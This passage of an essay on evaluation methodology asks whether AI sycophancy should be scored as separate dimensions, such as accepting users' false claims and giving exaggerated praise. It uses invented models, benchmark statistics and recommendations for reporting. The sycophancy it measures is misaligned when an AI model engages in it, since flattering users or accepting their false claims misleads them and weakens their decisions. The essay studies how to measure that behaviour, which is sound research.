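Suppose an evaluation gives each model 100 prompts in which the user makes a false claim and 100 in which the user shows some mediocre work. The agreement score is the share of false claims the model accepts, and the praise score is the share of replies with exaggerated praise. Two invented models get the same average:

| | Agreement | Praise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
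| Model A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With 100 prompts, the 95% interval for a score of 0.4 runs from about 0.3 to 0.5, and the interval for a score of 0 ends at about 0.04, so these differences are not noise. A school that wants a tutor should prefer B, while a novelist who wants honest comments might prefer A. Training B to resist false claims would achieve nothing, because it already resists them. The tie depends partly on the test's mix of prompts. With 300 false claims and 100 pieces of work, the pooled score would be 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B.

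So the average loses information, but every average does. To justify two dimensions, the separate scores should also predict behaviour outside the test. Suppose researchers measure how often a model leaves a user's mistake uncorrected in long conversations about spreadsheets. The rate is 0.36 for A and 0.12 for B. It is 0.36 for a model that scores 0.4 on both agreement and praise, and 0.04 for one that scores 0 on both. The formulas that best fit these four models are

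rate = 0.06 + 0.8 × average

rate = 0.06 + 0.7 × agreement + 0.1 × praise

The formula with separate scores can't fit these four models worse, because it has an extra number to adjust. The real test is how well each formula predicts four new models:

| Model | Agreement | Praise | Predicted from the average | Predicted from both scores | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
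| F | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| G | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| H | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Predictions from the average of the two scores have a mean error of 0.06, and predictions from the separate scores have a mean error of 0.02, so the split passes. If the observed rates had been 0.22, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.31, the errors would have been 0.005 for the average and 0.045 for the separate scores, and the split would have failed.

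However, agreement alone predicts uncorrected mistakes with the formula 0.08 + 0.7 × agreement, which is off by slightly less than 0.02. Praise adds nothing to that prediction, so the developer needs to check whether it predicts some other behaviour, such as how much a model overrates a weak essay. If it predicts nothing, the developer could drop it, or keep it simply because users dislike flattery.

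Four models are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real test would need dozens. Researchers should also leave out whole model families at a time, as Yax and colleagues did. No study seems to have run this test for sycophancy, but there is some evidence that the parts of sycophancy affect users differently. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

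The same test can show when to stop splitting. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tries to go further than the split that Vennemeyer and colleagues proposed by dividing sycophantic agreement into subtypes. Even if those subtypes have different directions inside a model, an evaluation needs separate scores for them only if the scores predict something that the agreement score doesn't.

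### What a revision costs

Proposing a new dimension takes much less work than checking it. Ye and colleagues list four papers that together divide sycophancy into 12 subtypes, which overlap and don't correspond neatly. Showing that 12 dimensions are all distinct requires comparing 66 pairs, with at least two tests for each dimension. Splitting also makes each score less precise. A score of 0.2 from 400 prompts has a margin of error of about 0.04. If the developer divides those prompts equally among four dimensions, the margin for the same score doubles to about 0.08.

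Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy to assume that two things differ because their names do. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but according to Ye and colleagues, the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT's tests of personal advice. Both statements can be true if OpenAI mainly reduced agreement with false claims, which is also called sycophancy. If Desai's result holds up, "reasoning" and "knowledge" may be two names for the same thing in current benchmarks, which would make treating them as separate an example of the jangle fallacy.

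Redefining a dimension can also make scores from before and after the change incomparable. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the reply moves towards it, and the reply sacrifices independent judgment or appropriate correction as a result. This is broader than definitions that require a factual error, but it excludes praise that leaves the model's judgment intact. If all of Model B's flattery is of this kind, its praise score falls from 0.4 to 0 when the definition changes. A graph of the scores over time would show an apparent improvement, although the model had not changed. Freiesleben points out that revising a construct's definition also adjusts its relations to neighbouring constructs, so old findings about what sycophancy predicts may no longer apply.

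Splitting a dimension causes the most trouble for safety thresholds. Suppose a developer promises to release only models with an average sycophancy score below 0.25. Models A and B both pass. If the developer splits the dimension and applies the same limit to each score, both fail. If it raises the limit to 0.5 so that they pass, a model that scores 0.45 on both also passes, although its average is far above the old limit. The developer can't calculate the new limit from the old one. It has to base the new limit on the harm it is meant to prevent, preferably before anyone knows which models will pass. The old limit should stay in force until the new one is set.

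Laws face the same problem. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A California bill, SB 1119, instead defines excessive sycophancy by its likely effect, as behaviour that would "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". That wording would still apply if the dimensions changed. But as Ye and colleagues object, the bill doesn't specify which behaviours have this effect, so someone still has to measure them.

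The drawbacks of revising a dimension are a good reason not to do it for a tiny gain in prediction, but a weaker reason to keep a misleading dimension. A developer can publish the old average next to the new scores for a few years at almost no expense.

### Current practice

Most benchmarks don't come with enough evidence to make these decisions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, report what 29 experts found when they reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences:

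| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Treat it as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, including that of "harmlessness". The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes benchmarks whose developers only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The 16.0% figure is the most worrying for anyone who wants to revise a dimension, because without a margin of error nobody can tell whether two scores differ.

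When two of the review's experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review covers benchmarks from 2018 to 2024 and leaves out those that companies release without peer review, so practice at the large developers may be better or worse than the review suggests.

In a checklist for benchmark developers, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component of a composite separately, testing how much the answer format affects scores, and comparing results on a revised benchmark with results on the original. They apply the checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its creators say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues recommend finding out how much each contributes. If reading accounts for most of the errors, "mathematical reasoning" is the wrong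 name for what the benchmark measures.

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim someone wants to make, and ask for more evidence the further it goes beyond the test. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry:

- To claim that a model can answer such questions, one has to show that the set covers the subject and that the result holds in other settings.
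- To claim that it would do well in a PhD qualifying exam, one also has to show that GPQA scores predict exam scores.
- To claim that it can reason, one needs the full range of evidence, including convergent and discriminant validity. GPQA's creators had not compared it with other tests of reasoning, and it may partly measure memorised knowledge.

This approach can make a revision unnecessary. If GPQA scores predicted exam results well, a university could use them for that purpose even if psychologists and computer scientists never agreed on what reasoning is. The framework helps less with deciding when to replace a dimension. Salaudeen and colleagues say their ratings of the evidence are subjective, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same benchmark. For decisions under such uncertainty, they sensibly advise settling in advance how much risk is acceptable, demanding stronger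 evidence where mistakes would do more harm, and publishing the reasons.

### What an evaluation report should state

There is no shortage of advice on evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies, which agree that reporting is one of the weak areas. For someone who may later need to split, merge or redefine a dimension, the most useful things to report are these:

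- the exact definition of each dimension, with a version number and examples of what it excludes
- which questions belong to which dimension, and how the report weights them in any total
- the format of the questions, who or what graded the answers, and whether the test used single questions or longer conversations
- the reliability and margin of error of each score, and how many models are at the floor or ceiling
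- which models descend from one another or belong to the same family
- which scores the developer expects to agree, which it expects to differ, and what result would make it change the list
- which version of the definition each safety threshold refers to, and who decides on a new threshold if the definition changes
- after a revision, the scores of at least a few models under both the old and the new definition

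The report should also include each model's result on every question. Nobody could discover from the averages of 0.2 alone that models A and B behave differently. A later researcher can also use the individual results to regroup the questions under a new definition and rescore models that are no longer available to test. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips to collect such results for 53 models. They published the results, so the developer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and check which existing benchmarks it agrees with.
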